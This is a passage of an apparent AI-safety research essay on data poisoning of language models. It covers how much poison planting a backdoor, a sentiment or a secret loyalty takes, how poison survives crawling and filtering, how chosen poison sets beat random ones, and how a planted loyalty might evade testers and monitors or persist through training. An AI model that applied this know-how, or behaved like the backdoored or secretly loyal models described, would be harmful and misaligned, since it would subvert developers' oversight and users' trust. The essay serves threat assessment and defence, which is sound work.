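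The distance in the formula is hard to pin down because it depends on how much text counts as one observation. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time is at a distance of 0.01 from a fair coin on a single toss, but about 0.68 over 10,000 tosses, because small differences accumulate. Similarly, a slight bias in word choice might be negligible when measured on single tokens but large when measured on whole documents.

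Estimating the distance from samples is even harder. Almost every long document is unique, so two samples of clean web pages would share few documents, and comparing document frequencies would give a distance close to 1. Training a classifier to tell clean documents from poisoned ones is more practical. If it labels a fraction *a* of a balanced test set correctly, the distance must be at least 2*a* − 1. Low accuracy doesn't show that the distance is small, since a better classifier might exist.

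Total variation also stops rising once the poison is unmistakable. If clean data would never contain either, 250 pages of random symbols add as much total variation as 250 pages that carefully teach a secret loyalty. Some other distances would distinguish them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, keeps growing as the poison becomes less probable under *P*, so it would be far larger for random symbols than for fluent lies. But strangeness is not what makes poison effective. Draganov and colleagues made some datasets by pushing a model's internal activity towards praise of Catholicism while it wrote. Some of these datasets were very overt, but they worked significantly less well than subtler data from a model simply instructed to love Catholicism.

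### Influence on the trained model

Researchers could measure the poison's effect on the model instead of how unusual the poison is. Influence methods estimate how much each training example contributes to a result, for instance by comparing the direction in which the example pushes the parameters with the direction that makes the payload more likely. If these contributions were additive, their sum would be an appealing measure of the amount of poison, because documents with larger effects would count for more.

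Muhamed and colleagues show that they don't add up. They write the success of a poison set *S* as

*R*(*S*) = *c* + Σ *aᵢzᵢ* + Σ *bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ* + …

where *zᵢ* is 1 if example *i* is in the set and 0 if it isn't. The *aᵢ* are individual contributions, and the *bᵢⱼ* are interactions between pairs. A negative interaction means that two examples partly repeat each other, and a positive one means that they do more together than apart. A sum of influence scores leaves the interactions out.

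The interactions between examples are large. In one experiment, the researchers built up a poison set one example at a time, always adding the example that helped most. The attack's success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single example achieved 0%, and the four examples that did best individually achieved 49% together. In another experiment, with a smaller model, the researchers searched a larger pool and found examples with higher influence scores, but the attack's success rate fell from 36% to 16%.

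A document can't have one weight that holds for every attack, because potency isn't a fixed property of an example. In *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) tested different triggers on image classifiers and concluded that a sample's efficiency comes from its interaction with the trigger.

Even a perfect influence score would be a poor unit for testing whether sophisticated behaviours need more poison. If the amount of poison were defined by its contribution to an attack's success, two attacks with the same success rate would have used about the same amount by definition, however many documents each took. Researchers need a unit they can measure without knowing whether the attack worked.

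### The attacker's cost

Money or effort may be the most useful unit for someone assessing a threat. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers datasets that developers distribute as lists of web addresses, so that each user downloads the content separately. Some of the listed domains expire, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. The attack can then be measured by its cost per poisoned address, which is lowest for cheap domains that host many of the listed addresses. The paper also points out that Wikipedia's official snapshots follow a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to land just before the snapshot.

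Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of a corpus called Dolma. That would make Wikipedia about 4% of Dolma. Graf and colleagues give a much lower figure of 0.067%, but it is a share of documents rather than tokens, and of a later corpus. It therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.27%, and the two may not conflict.

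The effort needed to plant poison depends heavily on how the attacker gets it into the training data. Placing 250 documents might take an outsider months and an insider an afternoon, although the effect on the model would be the same. An attacker can also use computing power to reduce the amount of poison needed. When Muhamed and colleagues chose four poisoned examples at random, the attack succeeded 4% of the time on average. After about 3,000 trial runs of fine-tuning and testing, they had a set of four that succeeded 78% of the time.

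### Published, collected, kept and trained on

Any of these units can refer to four different amounts: the poison that an attacker publishes, the part that a crawler collects, the part that survives filtering, and the part that the model trains on. Graf and colleagues note that neither Carlini's group nor Zhang's traced poison through text extraction and filtering. Graf's group does so in its own estimate. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have comments, about 4,500 of the inserted comments would survive conversion to plain text, and 250 would pass the filters. The overall success rate is therefore 0.13% per page tried. A posted comment has about a 4% chance of reaching the training set, so 250 posted comments would put about ten there, whereas applying the 0.13% rate to them would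 give less than one.

The estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is, for two reasons. It starts with pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so it leaves out pages that the crawler never visits. It also counts every page with comments as usable, although fewer than a quarter of such pages let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those, 250 documents would require more than 800,000 pages.

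Most of the loss happens in filtering. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the poisoned pages, the language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left. These filters evaluate whole pages and weren't designed to detect poison. Overall, 5.5% of poisoned pages passed all three, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers don't consider significant.

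*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) estimates how many pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in a maze of generated pages, survive filtering, and checks the estimate against a real corpus. When the researchers reproduced the filters of FineWeb, a public corpus built from Common Crawl, 3.0% of the archived maze pages survived. They then searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls that had captured 36 maze pages, and found one of those pages. A 3.0% survival rate would leave about one, though a single page is weak evidence for the exact rate.

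Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which removes some kinds of poison much more often than others. Graf and colleagues rewrote poisoned pages that had already passed the filters. Gibberish survived in only 1.2% of the pages containing it, while claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Of the passages meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, 70.0% kept their content, but only 6.7% kept the trigger. At these rates, an attacker who wanted 250 documents to survive rewriting intact would have to start with about 21,000 gibberish documents, but only about 380 containing a false claim about companies. An attack that teaches an easily learned behaviour may therefore still need many documents before rewriting, and a comparison of attacks could give different results depending on where in the pipeline someone counts the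 poison.

The amount of poison a model is trained on depends on how the developer samples the corpus, because a document that passes every filter might be used once, several times or not at all. The figure of 250 documents in the gibberish experiment is an amount trained on.

### Defining the minimum

Once researchers have chosen a unit and a stage of the pipeline, they can define the minimum sufficient mass precisely. Fix a behaviour *b*, the clean data *C*, a training pipeline *A* that includes the model, and a required success rate *s*. Let μ(*S*) be the mass of a poison set *S*. Then

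*m*\* = min { μ(*S*) : average ASR of *A*(*C* + *S*) ≥ *s* }

where *A*(*C* + *S*) is the model that results from training on the clean data and the poison together, and the average is over the randomness in training. For a backdoor, there should also be a limit on how often the payload appears without the trigger. If no poison set meets the conditions, there is no minimum, which covers the case of a model that is simply incapable of the behaviour.

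The "min" covers every poison set that anyone could write. One successful experiment shows that *m*\* is no larger than the mass used. A failed experiment shows only that one poison set, or one recipe for making such sets, wasn't good enough. To get a lower bound, a researcher would have to rule out every other set of that size, and there are too many to test. Muhamed and colleagues calculate that a pool of 900 candidate examples contains about 10²¹ different sets of nine, and the pool is a tiny selection from all possible text.

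This matters because poison sets of the same size can differ widely in their effect. In their full-scale fine-tuning runs, random sets of nine examples made the model refuse harmless requests 20% of the time on average, while the best set they found did so 80% of the time. Trying more random sets doesn't necessarily turn up one of the strongest. In the smaller version with four examples, the best of 1,500 random sets reached only 39%, about half of what a better search achieved. Random search did much better with a shopping agent, where the best of 750 random sets reached 84%, compared with 91% for the chosen set.

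Researchers have known for years that some poisoned samples are more effective than others against image classifiers. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia and colleagues, 2022) found that choosing samples well cut the number needed for a given success rate by 25% to 53% when the attacker knew the victim's model, and by 9% to 59% when the attacker didn't. In later work by the same group, Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of a standard image dataset and got a success rate of 92.3% with chosen samples, compared with 87.1% with random ones. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods which score samples one by one tend to pick redundant ones. Its own method, which selects for variety, beat six others in all six of the paper's tests.

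These savings depend on the victim's training, so the minimum amount of poison measured for one training pipeline may be a poor guide to the minimum for another. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) reports that samples chosen by rehearsing the attack on a stand-in model lose some of their advantage when the real training differs from the rehearsal. Muhamed and colleagues found something similar when they tested their chosen sets on nine other language models. For two of the backdoors, the chosen sets beat random ones on six of the nine models, but for the third they did so on only four.

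The design of the poison can matter even more than the selection. With the same trigger and the same 0.1% dose, Hu and colleagues got a Pass@32 of 3.2% from documents that showed an agent running the attacker's command, and 92.7% from ordinary prose that described the rule. If they had tried only the first design, they might have concluded that 100 million tokens of poison were far too few.

The failure of 100 gibberish documents shows only that 100 documents of that kind are too few for those models, because they all came from one recipe. Some other kind might succeed with fewer than 100. Comparisons between behaviours have a similar problem. If gibberish works at some dose and a hidden agenda fails, the hidden agenda may need more poison, or the researchers may have written worse poison for it. A fair comparison would need similar effort put into writing the poison for both.

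### Estimating a threshold

Nobody can search every poison set, so it is more realistic to estimate the threshold for a particular recipe. To do this, researchers train models with several doses of poison, including zero, and measure how often the attack succeeds on each. They can start with doses spaced by a constant factor, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400 documents, and then add more doses near the point where the success rate starts to rise.

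The success rate usually follows an S-shaped curve. One simple version is

ASR(*m*) = 1 / (1 + (*m*₅₀/*m*)^*k*)

where *m* is the dose, *m*₅₀ is the dose that gives 50% success, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. The dose for a success rate *s* is then *m*₅₀ × (*s*/(1 − *s*))^(1/*k*). With invented values of *m*₅₀ = 150 and *k* = 4, the threshold is about 212 documents for 80% success and 260 for 90%, so it means little without the success rate attached.

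Each dose needs several training runs with different random seeds. Testing one model on 1,000 prompts gives a precise success rate for that model, but almost no information about how much the next run will differ. With 0.1% poison, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained with their more effective trigger and design had final Pass@32 rates from 24.4% to 83.5%. The mean was 51.9%, which puts the third model at about 48%. The dose therefore passes a 50% threshold on average, even though two of the three models fall short of it. Researchers have to decide in advance whether "sufficient" refers to the average success rate or to the proportion of runs that succeed.

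Three runs also give only a rough estimate of how often a recipe works. One that works only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three runs about one time in twenty. With a single run per dose, a smaller dose can even appear more effective than a larger one. Hu and colleagues trained one model at each of their lower doses, and after all post-training the payload appeared for 0.8% of prompts at a dose of 0.01%, but for 1.4% at a dose twenty times smaller. They attribute this to noise, which is reasonable because the gap is about six prompts in a thousand.

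Souly and colleagues handled variation between runs fairly well in their German experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo. With 1,000 training examples, they tested most amounts of poison twice, but tested amounts from 30 to 60 poisoned examples three times, since results varied most in that range. For an estimate that applies beyond one particular set of poisoned examples, each run should also use a new set, because the choice of set can affect the result as much as the random seed. Resampling the runs and refitting the curve many times then gives a range for the threshold.

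Testing a model as it trains and plotting attack success against the poison processed so far takes less compute than training a separate model for each amount of poison. The resulting curve shows when a backdoor appears, but a model halfway through a run with 500 poisoned documents differs from a finished model trained on 250. The halfway model is still training at a higher learning rate, and it hasn't yet trained on the rest of the clean data, which might weaken the backdoor.

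A curve relating attack success to the amount of poison can mislead if its units are mislabeled. Souly and colleagues fitted the formula ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β) to their German pretraining experiments, where ASR is the attack success rate and β is defined as the number of poisoned samples. The formula gives 80% success at a β of about 3.2. That can't mean three samples, because in the test the formula seems to describe, the model trained on 1,024 poisoned sequences at a time and success was high after four such batches. β almost certainly counts batches, which makes the threshold for 80% success about 3,300 sequences.

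## When the count matters and when the share matters

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed as they added clean data. Draganov and colleagues got a result that seems to contradict this. They tried to make a model express fondness for Catholicism in general, without using a trigger, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. They concluded that the share of poisoned data mattered rather than the count.

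Both results can be true if clean data interferes with some planted behaviours and not with others. Some attacks would then need more poisoned examples as the training set grows, while others would need the same number.

### The sentiment experiments

Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemma-3-12B, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-13B. They tried to give each model a positive sentiment towards an arbitrarily chosen target: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. To measure success, they asked the model for its favourite thing in the target's category, wording the question 50 ways, and counted how often it named the target. The attack worked for nearly all combinations of model and target, and the poison survived strong filtering. But in most of these runs the whole dataset was poison, so they provide little evidence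 about how much was necessary.

The experiments on the amount of poison used only Gemma-3 and Catholicism. The researchers built training sets of 5,000 or 10,000 examples and varied the proportion that was poisoned. They also sorted the prompts by how open-ended they were (a request for a story allows many more answers than a sum does). The model named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts, but less than 20% of the time when the prompts were only moderately open-ended. Both datasets had the same count and share of poisoned examples, so neither measure is enough to predict success without knowing what the examples are like.

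The natural way to show that the share matters is to keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and add clean data. The researchers used two sizes of training set, so they could make this comparison, but the one they describe explicitly keeps the share fixed and doubles the count. They come closer in their February post, where they write that a dataset of half open-ended poison and half clean data "doesn't do anything". They don't give the dataset's size, but if it had 10,000 examples, it contained the same 5,000 poisoned ones that worked well alone, and the clean data must have stopped them from working.

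This observation also raises a doubt about the main comparison. If a dataset with 50% poison had no effect, one with 40% probably had little, so the two mixtures may have tied near zero. That would fit a rule based on the share, but also one that requires more than 4,000 poisoned examples. The post's wording may be loose, because the paper claims only that the half-clean mixture was significantly less effective than one with weaker poison in place of the clean data. Still, the evidence that the share matters comes from one pair of mixtures, with one model and one target.

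### Clean data that pushes back

A reader of the February post suggested an explanation for the conflict. A rare trigger never appears in clean data, so training on clean data can't teach the model to behave normally when it sees the trigger. A general sentiment is meant to affect all of the model's answers, so every ordinary answer in the clean data counteracts it. The reader thought this fitted an earlier Anthropic study of "sleeper agents" (models with a hidden harmful behaviour), and took that study to show that trainers can't remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

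A toy model makes the explanation more precise. Suppose that in some context *c*, the training data contains poison(*c*) examples of the planted behaviour and clean(*c*) examples of the model doing something else, and that nothing else distinguishes the two kinds. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to the planted behaviour in that context. Training tries to make the data as probable as possible, which means maximising

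poison(*c*) × ln *q* + clean(*c*) × ln(1 − *q*).

The maximum comes where poison(*c*)/*q* = clean(*c*)/(1 − *q*), and therefore

*q* = poison(*c*) / (poison(*c*) + clean(*c*)).

In this formula, *q* is an upper limit on how often the planted behaviour appears, because a model that has learned the poison badly will show the behaviour less often. None of the studies tests the formula, so the values below are illustrations.

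| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples in the context | Clean examples in the context | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a unique trigger, corpus of any size | 250 | 0 | 1 |
| Broad sentiment | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0.4 |
| Broad sentiment, everything doubled | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0.4 |
| Broad sentiment, more clean data only | 2,000 | 6,000 | 0.25 |

For the backdoor, the context is an input containing the trigger. No clean document contains the trigger, so the ceiling stays at 1 regardless of corpus size. For the sentiment attack, the context is any ordinary prompt, so every clean example dilutes the poison. The two mixtures therefore have the same ceiling, as they must to fit Draganov and colleagues' result. The experiment in the last row would tell us more.

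A trigger that sometimes occurs in ordinary text falls between these cases. If 250 poisoned documents share a phrase with 750 clean ones, the ceiling is 0.25. In a corpus ten times larger, 7,500 clean documents would contain the phrase, and the ceiling would drop to about 0.03. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) supports this reasoning with a formal analysis. It bounds how well a poisoned model performs with and without the trigger, and concludes that the most effective trigger moves an input in the direction where clean data becomes sparse fastest.

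The toy model makes the simplifying assumption that the language model picks answers in proportion to their probability. A language model that always gives its most probable answer could name Catholicism every time at *q* = 0.4, if the other 60% were spread over many religions. The toy model also uses "context" in a broad sense. Few of the clean examples can have been about religion, so they must have counteracted the sentiment less directly than by naming a different favourite, perhaps by keeping the model's general manner close to what it was before.

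### A high ceiling is not enough

One poisoned document with a unique trigger would also have a ceiling of 1, but nobody expects one document to be enough, because the model needs some minimum number of examples to learn the behaviour, however little the clean data interferes. A hundred gibberish documents failed in every model that Souly and colleagues trained, and Hu and colleagues had no successes when they used 250 documents to try to plant a backdoor that runs commands. In the 161 fine-tuning runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and the behaviour tended to appear on inputs without the trigger once poisoned data outnumbered clean data.

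The count and the share of poisoned data can both matter. The count matters because the model needs enough poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, and the share matters because those examples must outweigh any clean data that contradicts it. Only the first requirement matters for a rare trigger, but the second would probably be much harder to meet for a broad behaviour in a large corpus.

### What happens when developers dilute bad data

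Research on emergent misalignment tests the explanation better than the sentiment experiments do. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Developers might hope to prevent this by mixing in good data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed in varying proportions with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

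Including good data kept misaligned answers to ordinary questions rare. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. But both models gave them much more often when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the code examples. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of these questions and GPT-4.1 to 31.2%. With 90%, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%.

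The toy model predicts roughly this if each kind of prompt is its own context. The ordinary questions resemble the good data and nothing in the poison, so the ceiling there is close to zero even when good data is scarce. The code-like questions resemble only the poison, so good data about other things doesn't lower the ceiling. On the code-like questions, more than quadrupling the share of insecure code made little difference to GPT-4o and a moderate difference to GPT-4.1. On certain questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then declined, which the overall rates don't show and the toy model can't explain.

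The pattern held when the good and bad data were much more alike. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. With 20% bad recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when someone was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. Although nobody had designed a trigger, the clean recipes had confined the bad behaviour to situations they didn't cover.

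*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mixed harmful data containing a deliberate trigger with varying amounts of benign data. In a 14-billion-parameter model trained on medical data, the rate of misaligned answers with the trigger fell only from 22.8% with no benign data to 18.5% with the largest proportion. This fits the idea that clean data does little to weaken behaviour tied to a trigger. The result without the trigger fits less well, because the rate was 0.0% even with no benign data. Something other than opposing examples must therefore have kept the behaviour tied to its trigger.

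### Broad behaviours in pretraining

The evidence from pretraining is more limited. Graf and colleagues planted a preference between companies, and it was about equally strong in base models of every size. At the highest of their three poison shares, 0.1% of tokens, the smallest model was trained on about 2.6 million poisoned tokens and the largest on 52 million. If only the count mattered, one might expect a stronger preference in the larger models. But model size increased along with the count, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the share.

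It is striking that shares this small had any effect, when Draganov and colleagues apparently saw little at 50%. The toy model suggests a reason. The poison competes only with clean text that compares the same two companies, and such text is rare. A thousandth of the whole corpus could easily be most of what the model reads on the subject. The share that matters is the share within the relevant context, which nobody has measured in any of these experiments. (The two groups also measured success differently. Graf and colleagues checked which company the model considered more probable in a sentence, which is a much more sensitive test than asking for a favourite.)

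At the far end of the scale is a payload that affects everything the model writes. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how a general corruption of the training text reduces a model's quality. They compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same size and training length, and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

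Δ ≈ *Cε*^*a*

where *ε* is the poison share, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They used larger shares than researchers who plant backdoors, because they wanted to change the model's overall quality.

A power law has no threshold, so the minimum sufficient mass for this kind of damage depends on how much damage one chooses to count. The exponent *a* determines how quickly that minimum grows with the chosen level of damage. If *a* were 2, which Halder and colleagues prove is the normal value when the training objective changes smoothly with the share, ten times the poison would do a hundred times the damage. The exponents they fitted weren't whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but informative examples in the data. Their experiments don't settle whether the count or the share is the better measure, because changing the share at a fixed training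 length changes the count by the same factor.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

In the earlier examples, clean data either weakened the poison or had no effect on it, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that it can also help. The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a particular first name appeared. The examples contained no German, and the attack relied on subliminal learning to pass on the behavior. Trained on the poison alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the name, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't.

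The extra training steps weren't responsible, because training on the poisoned examples alone for equally long still produced no German. A lack of poisoned examples wasn't responsible either, since a model trained on 100,000 of them and no clean data answered in German at most 4.0% of the time. When the size of the training set was fixed, the backdoor was strongest with 30% of the examples poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

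The effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. In another experiment, 600 examples with outdated bird names were meant to make the model write like someone from the nineteenth century when the trigger appeared. It did so at most 10.0% of the time until the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern bird names, which raised the rate to 71.9%. They found a similar effect in a small image classifier.

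Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a way of fitting weights to data that penalises large weights. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so training only on poisoned examples can't separate the effect of one from the other. Clean examples contain the task without the planted behaviour, so adding them links the behaviour to the trigger.

A stripped-down calculation shows how this works. Let *a* be the weight on the task and *b* the weight on the trigger. A poisoned example asks for *a* + *b* = 1, and a clean one asks for *a* = 0. With *n* poisoned and *m* clean examples, the model minimises

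*n*(1 − *a* − *b*)² + *ma*² + *λ*(*a*² + *kb*²)

where *λ* is the strength of the penalty and *k* makes the trigger more expensive to rely on than the task. The test questions have nothing to do with the task, so the backdoor works on them only if *b* is large. With the invented values *λ* = 100 and *k* = 9, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *b* ≈ 0.10, because the model attributes nearly everything to the task. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises *b* to 0.84. But with only 100 poisoned examples, *b* never gets above 0.10 however much clean data there is.

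The calculation therefore also gives a minimum count, and so did the experiments. Clarke and colleagues repeated the bird experiment on another model, Gemma-3-4b, with the same total amount of data but 100 poisoned examples instead of 600. The old-fashioned style appeared 7.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% with 600.

These results modify the explanation, which treats clean data as irrelevant to a rare trigger, but don't overturn it. Clean data that closely resembles the poison can help the model learn what the trigger is for, and a researcher who tests the poison without that data may conclude that the dose is far too small. It is unclear how often this happens in pretraining, where most web pages are unrelated to any particular poison. The effect was strongest when the clean examples matched the poison in task and format, and adding unrelated instructions weakened it.

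### Behaviours meant for many ordinary situations

The explanation makes a fairly strong prediction about broad behaviours, such as a model that subtly favours one government whenever it gives advice. The poison for such a behaviour has to compete with all the clean data in which the model, or the people it learned from, gave ordinary advice. Rearranging the toy formula, a ceiling of *q* requires

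poison(*c*) = clean(*c*) × *q*/(1 − *q*).

The amount of poison needed grows in proportion to the relevant clean data. If, for illustration, 1% of a 5.9-trillion-token corpus is relevant, even a 5% ceiling would require about 3.1 billion tokens of poison, more than 7,000 times as many as the 250 gibberish documents contain. If this is roughly right, the results with small amounts of poison are a poor guide to attacks meant to work everywhere, and the growth of training sets gives some protection against such attacks.

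An attacker has ways round this, however. The share matters when a lot of clean data contradicts the behaviour, and even a behaviour with far-reaching consequences may be contradicted by very little. A secret loyalty, for example, might affect a model's actions only in a few unusual situations, such as when someone asks it to help train its successor. If clean data about those situations is scarce, the loyalty would behave more like a backdoor, and the attack's success would depend mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The work on diluted data suggests that this could even happen by accident, because an attempt to plant a broad behaviour with too little poison might leave a narrow one that ordinary tests miss.

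Some existing evidence counts against the strictest version of the explanation. When Souly and colleagues trained models to answer German questions in English, the models' German backdoor weakened sharply, even though a developer could have written those examples without knowing the trigger. Under the toy model, data from other contexts shouldn't have affected the backdoor. Models evidently generalise from one context to another, which can help attackers or defenders.

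A proper test would plant the same payload twice, once with a rare trigger and once without a trigger, and keep the poison count and the number of training steps fixed while the clean data grows. The explanation would be wrong if the version without a trigger survived as well as the triggered one when the clean data covered the same situations, or if the triggered version weakened in proportion to the poison's share of the data. It would also be less plausible if a sentiment planted without a trigger weakened just as fast when the added data was computer code as when it was ordinary conversation, because code should counteract the sentiment much less. Draganov and colleagues have most of what they would need for this test. They also built a version of their attack in which mentioning Reagan triggers the fondness for Catholicism, but they trained it on only one mixture, of 25,000 poisoned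 and 25,000 clean examples.

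## What makes one planted behaviour harder than another

Whether a behaviour depends on a rare trigger seems to affect how much poison it needs. But the same trigger could produce either gibberish or a careful plan to help a foreign government, and most people would call the plan more sophisticated. Researchers have proposed several criteria for sophistication, which often rank the same behaviours differently.

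### Two axes and a ladder

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) places secret loyalties on two axes. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects what the model does. At the narrow end, the model responds only to a fixed trigger, such as a password. At the broad end, it checks every conversation for a chance to help its principal, the person or organisation it secretly serves. Action breadth is how much the model decides for itself what to do. At the narrow end, it always does the same thing, such as inserting one particular vulnerability into code. At the broad end, it does whatever it thinks would help the principal most.

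A behaviour can be broad on one axis and narrow on the other. For example, a password could unlock open-ended scheming, or a model could add the same slogan to every answer. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a post about the paper, researchers have built narrow loyalties, but nobody knows whether current methods can produce broad ones. There is therefore no data on the most worrying behaviours, which are broad on both axes.

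The action axis is also not always clear-cut. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* sharply distinguishes a backdoor, where the attacker specifies a behaviour, from a secret loyalty, where the attacker specifies a goal and the model works out what to do. But according to a footnote, a model could write a goal down as text and then act on it. The attack would then combine a fixed action, writing the text, with open-ended behaviour afterwards.

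Banerjee and Aarne instead rank planted behaviours in three tiers. The lowest is systematic ideological bias, such as a model that always favours the Chinese Communist Party. Basic backdoors are in the middle, and the highest tier is sophisticated secret loyalties, in which the model schemes for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They rank bias lowest because it is the least concerning, since evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about politically sensitive topics. That is a good reason to worry less about bias, but it isn't evidence of how much poisoned data bias needs. If ordinary training data works against broad behaviours, as the sentiment experiments suggest, bias could need far more poisoned data than a basic backdoor.

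Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that poisoned pretraining data could instil a sophisticated loyalty. They argue that an outsider can't control which documents survive filtering or how they influence the model, and that a loyalty may require changes too precise for such an indirect method. They are right about control, but it is less clear that a loyalty needs precision. Hu and colleagues planted a command through pretraining, and running an exact command is a more precise behaviour than serving a government's interests. A loyal model works out the details itself, so the attacker may need less precision, provided that the model generalises as the attacker hopes.

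### Triggers, conditions, concealment and persistence

Some triggers are harder to learn than others. A model can recognise a rare string by its spelling, but it needs some understanding of software to recognise code written for the American government. An attacker might also want the model to misbehave only when several conditions hold at once. Banerjee and Aarne describe a coding agent that inserts bugs only when it sees both signs of an American codebase and a second cue, such as a company name, that the developer's tests don't contain. Two conditions give four combinations and five give 32, but the model should misbehave in only one combination in either case. The poisoned data may therefore have to include training for when the model should behave normally, as well as for when it should misbehave.

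Another reason a narrower behaviour isn't automatically easier to plant is that trained behaviours sometimes spread. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an attacker who wants a model to favour North Korea only in conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. Training might instead produce a model that supports authoritarian governments everywhere, which testers would soon notice. The post finds little evidence that this will be a serious obstacle, since the loyalties researchers have planted so far mostly haven't spread.

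A rare trigger keeps a backdoor hidden without any extra skill from the model, because testers are unlikely to type the trigger. A model that is loyal in every conversation needs the additional skill of judging when someone might be watching. How much skill it needs depends partly on how defenders monitor it. The same post compares a model whose written reasoning is monitored to a sleeper agent permanently wired to a brain scanner.

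How hard it is to make a planted behaviour persist depends heavily on when it is planted. Suppose a training run lasts a year and an attacker plants a loyalty in the ninth month. Three months of legitimate training might remove it, so according to the post, the attacker would also have to teach the model to resist being changed. The same loyalty planted in the last week wouldn't need this, at least until the developer next updated the model.

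A single planted behaviour can combine several of these demands. The model in the example from *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* has to misbehave, hide it and pass it on. If each part worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would work together only about 51% of the time. Scoring the parts separately would therefore make the attack look much more successful than scoring them together.

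### Five behaviours and how they rank

The table places five behaviours on some of these scales. The rungs of the ladder follow Banerjee and Aarne's descriptions, and the other placements are judgements.

| Behaviour | Activation | Action | Rung of the ladder | What hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a rare string | Narrow | Fixed | Basic backdoor | The trigger |
| One exact command after a trigger | Narrow | Fixed | Basic backdoor | The trigger |
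| Answers to harmful requests after a password | Narrow | Varies with the request | Basic backdoor | The trigger |
| Praise for one country in all conversations | Broad | Varies with the topic | Systematic bias | Nothing |
| Secret loyalty without a trigger | Broad | Chosen by the model | Secret loyalty | The model's own judgement |

The secret loyalty ranks at or near the top on every scale, which is probably why people feel that they are all talking about the same thing. The order of the other four depends on the scale. Praise for one country ties with the secret loyalty on activation breadth but ranks below even gibberish on the ladder. It also has no trigger, which makes it the simplest of the five on that measure.

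The order of the exact command and the password also depends on the measure. The password ranks higher on action breadth, because the model has to write a different answer to each harmful request. The command ranks higher on how easily the model can get the payload wrong, because one wrong character can ruin it. Forethought's guess that a password for removing guardrails is easier to plant than a secret loyalty fits the action scale, because with the password the model answers whatever the user asks instead of choosing what to do. The password may also be easier to plant because the model has little to learn, since it could already write harmful answers before its safety training taught it to refuse.

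None of the scales can explain one result from Draganov and colleagues. They made models more favourable towards Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, but couldn't make them more favourable towards Reagan when a prompt mentioned Catholicism. The two behaviours have the same kind of trigger and payload, and the researchers tried to plant both with the same method. The difference in difficulty must have had something to do with Reagan and Catholicism themselves, or with what the models already associated with them, so a scale based only on the abstract form of a behaviour can't account for it.

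### Is the claim true by definition?

Draganov and colleagues define sophistication as how hard a behaviour is to train in. If "hard" means "needs a lot of poison", then more sophisticated attacks need more poison by definition, and no experiment could refute the claim. If a hidden agenda turned out to need only 50 documents, for example, it would just count as unsophisticated.

A defender could argue that defining sophistication by the amount of poison a behaviour needs still allows for discoveries. Scientists once defined temperature by how far a liquid expanded in a thermometer, which was useful because thermometers containing different liquids gave similar readings. Similarly, researchers could rank behaviours by the poison they need in one model, then check whether the ranking is the same in other models and at other stages of training. If it is, experiments on small models would help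 to predict which attacks are hard in large ones. If the ranking keeps changing, sophistication may not be a general property of behaviours.

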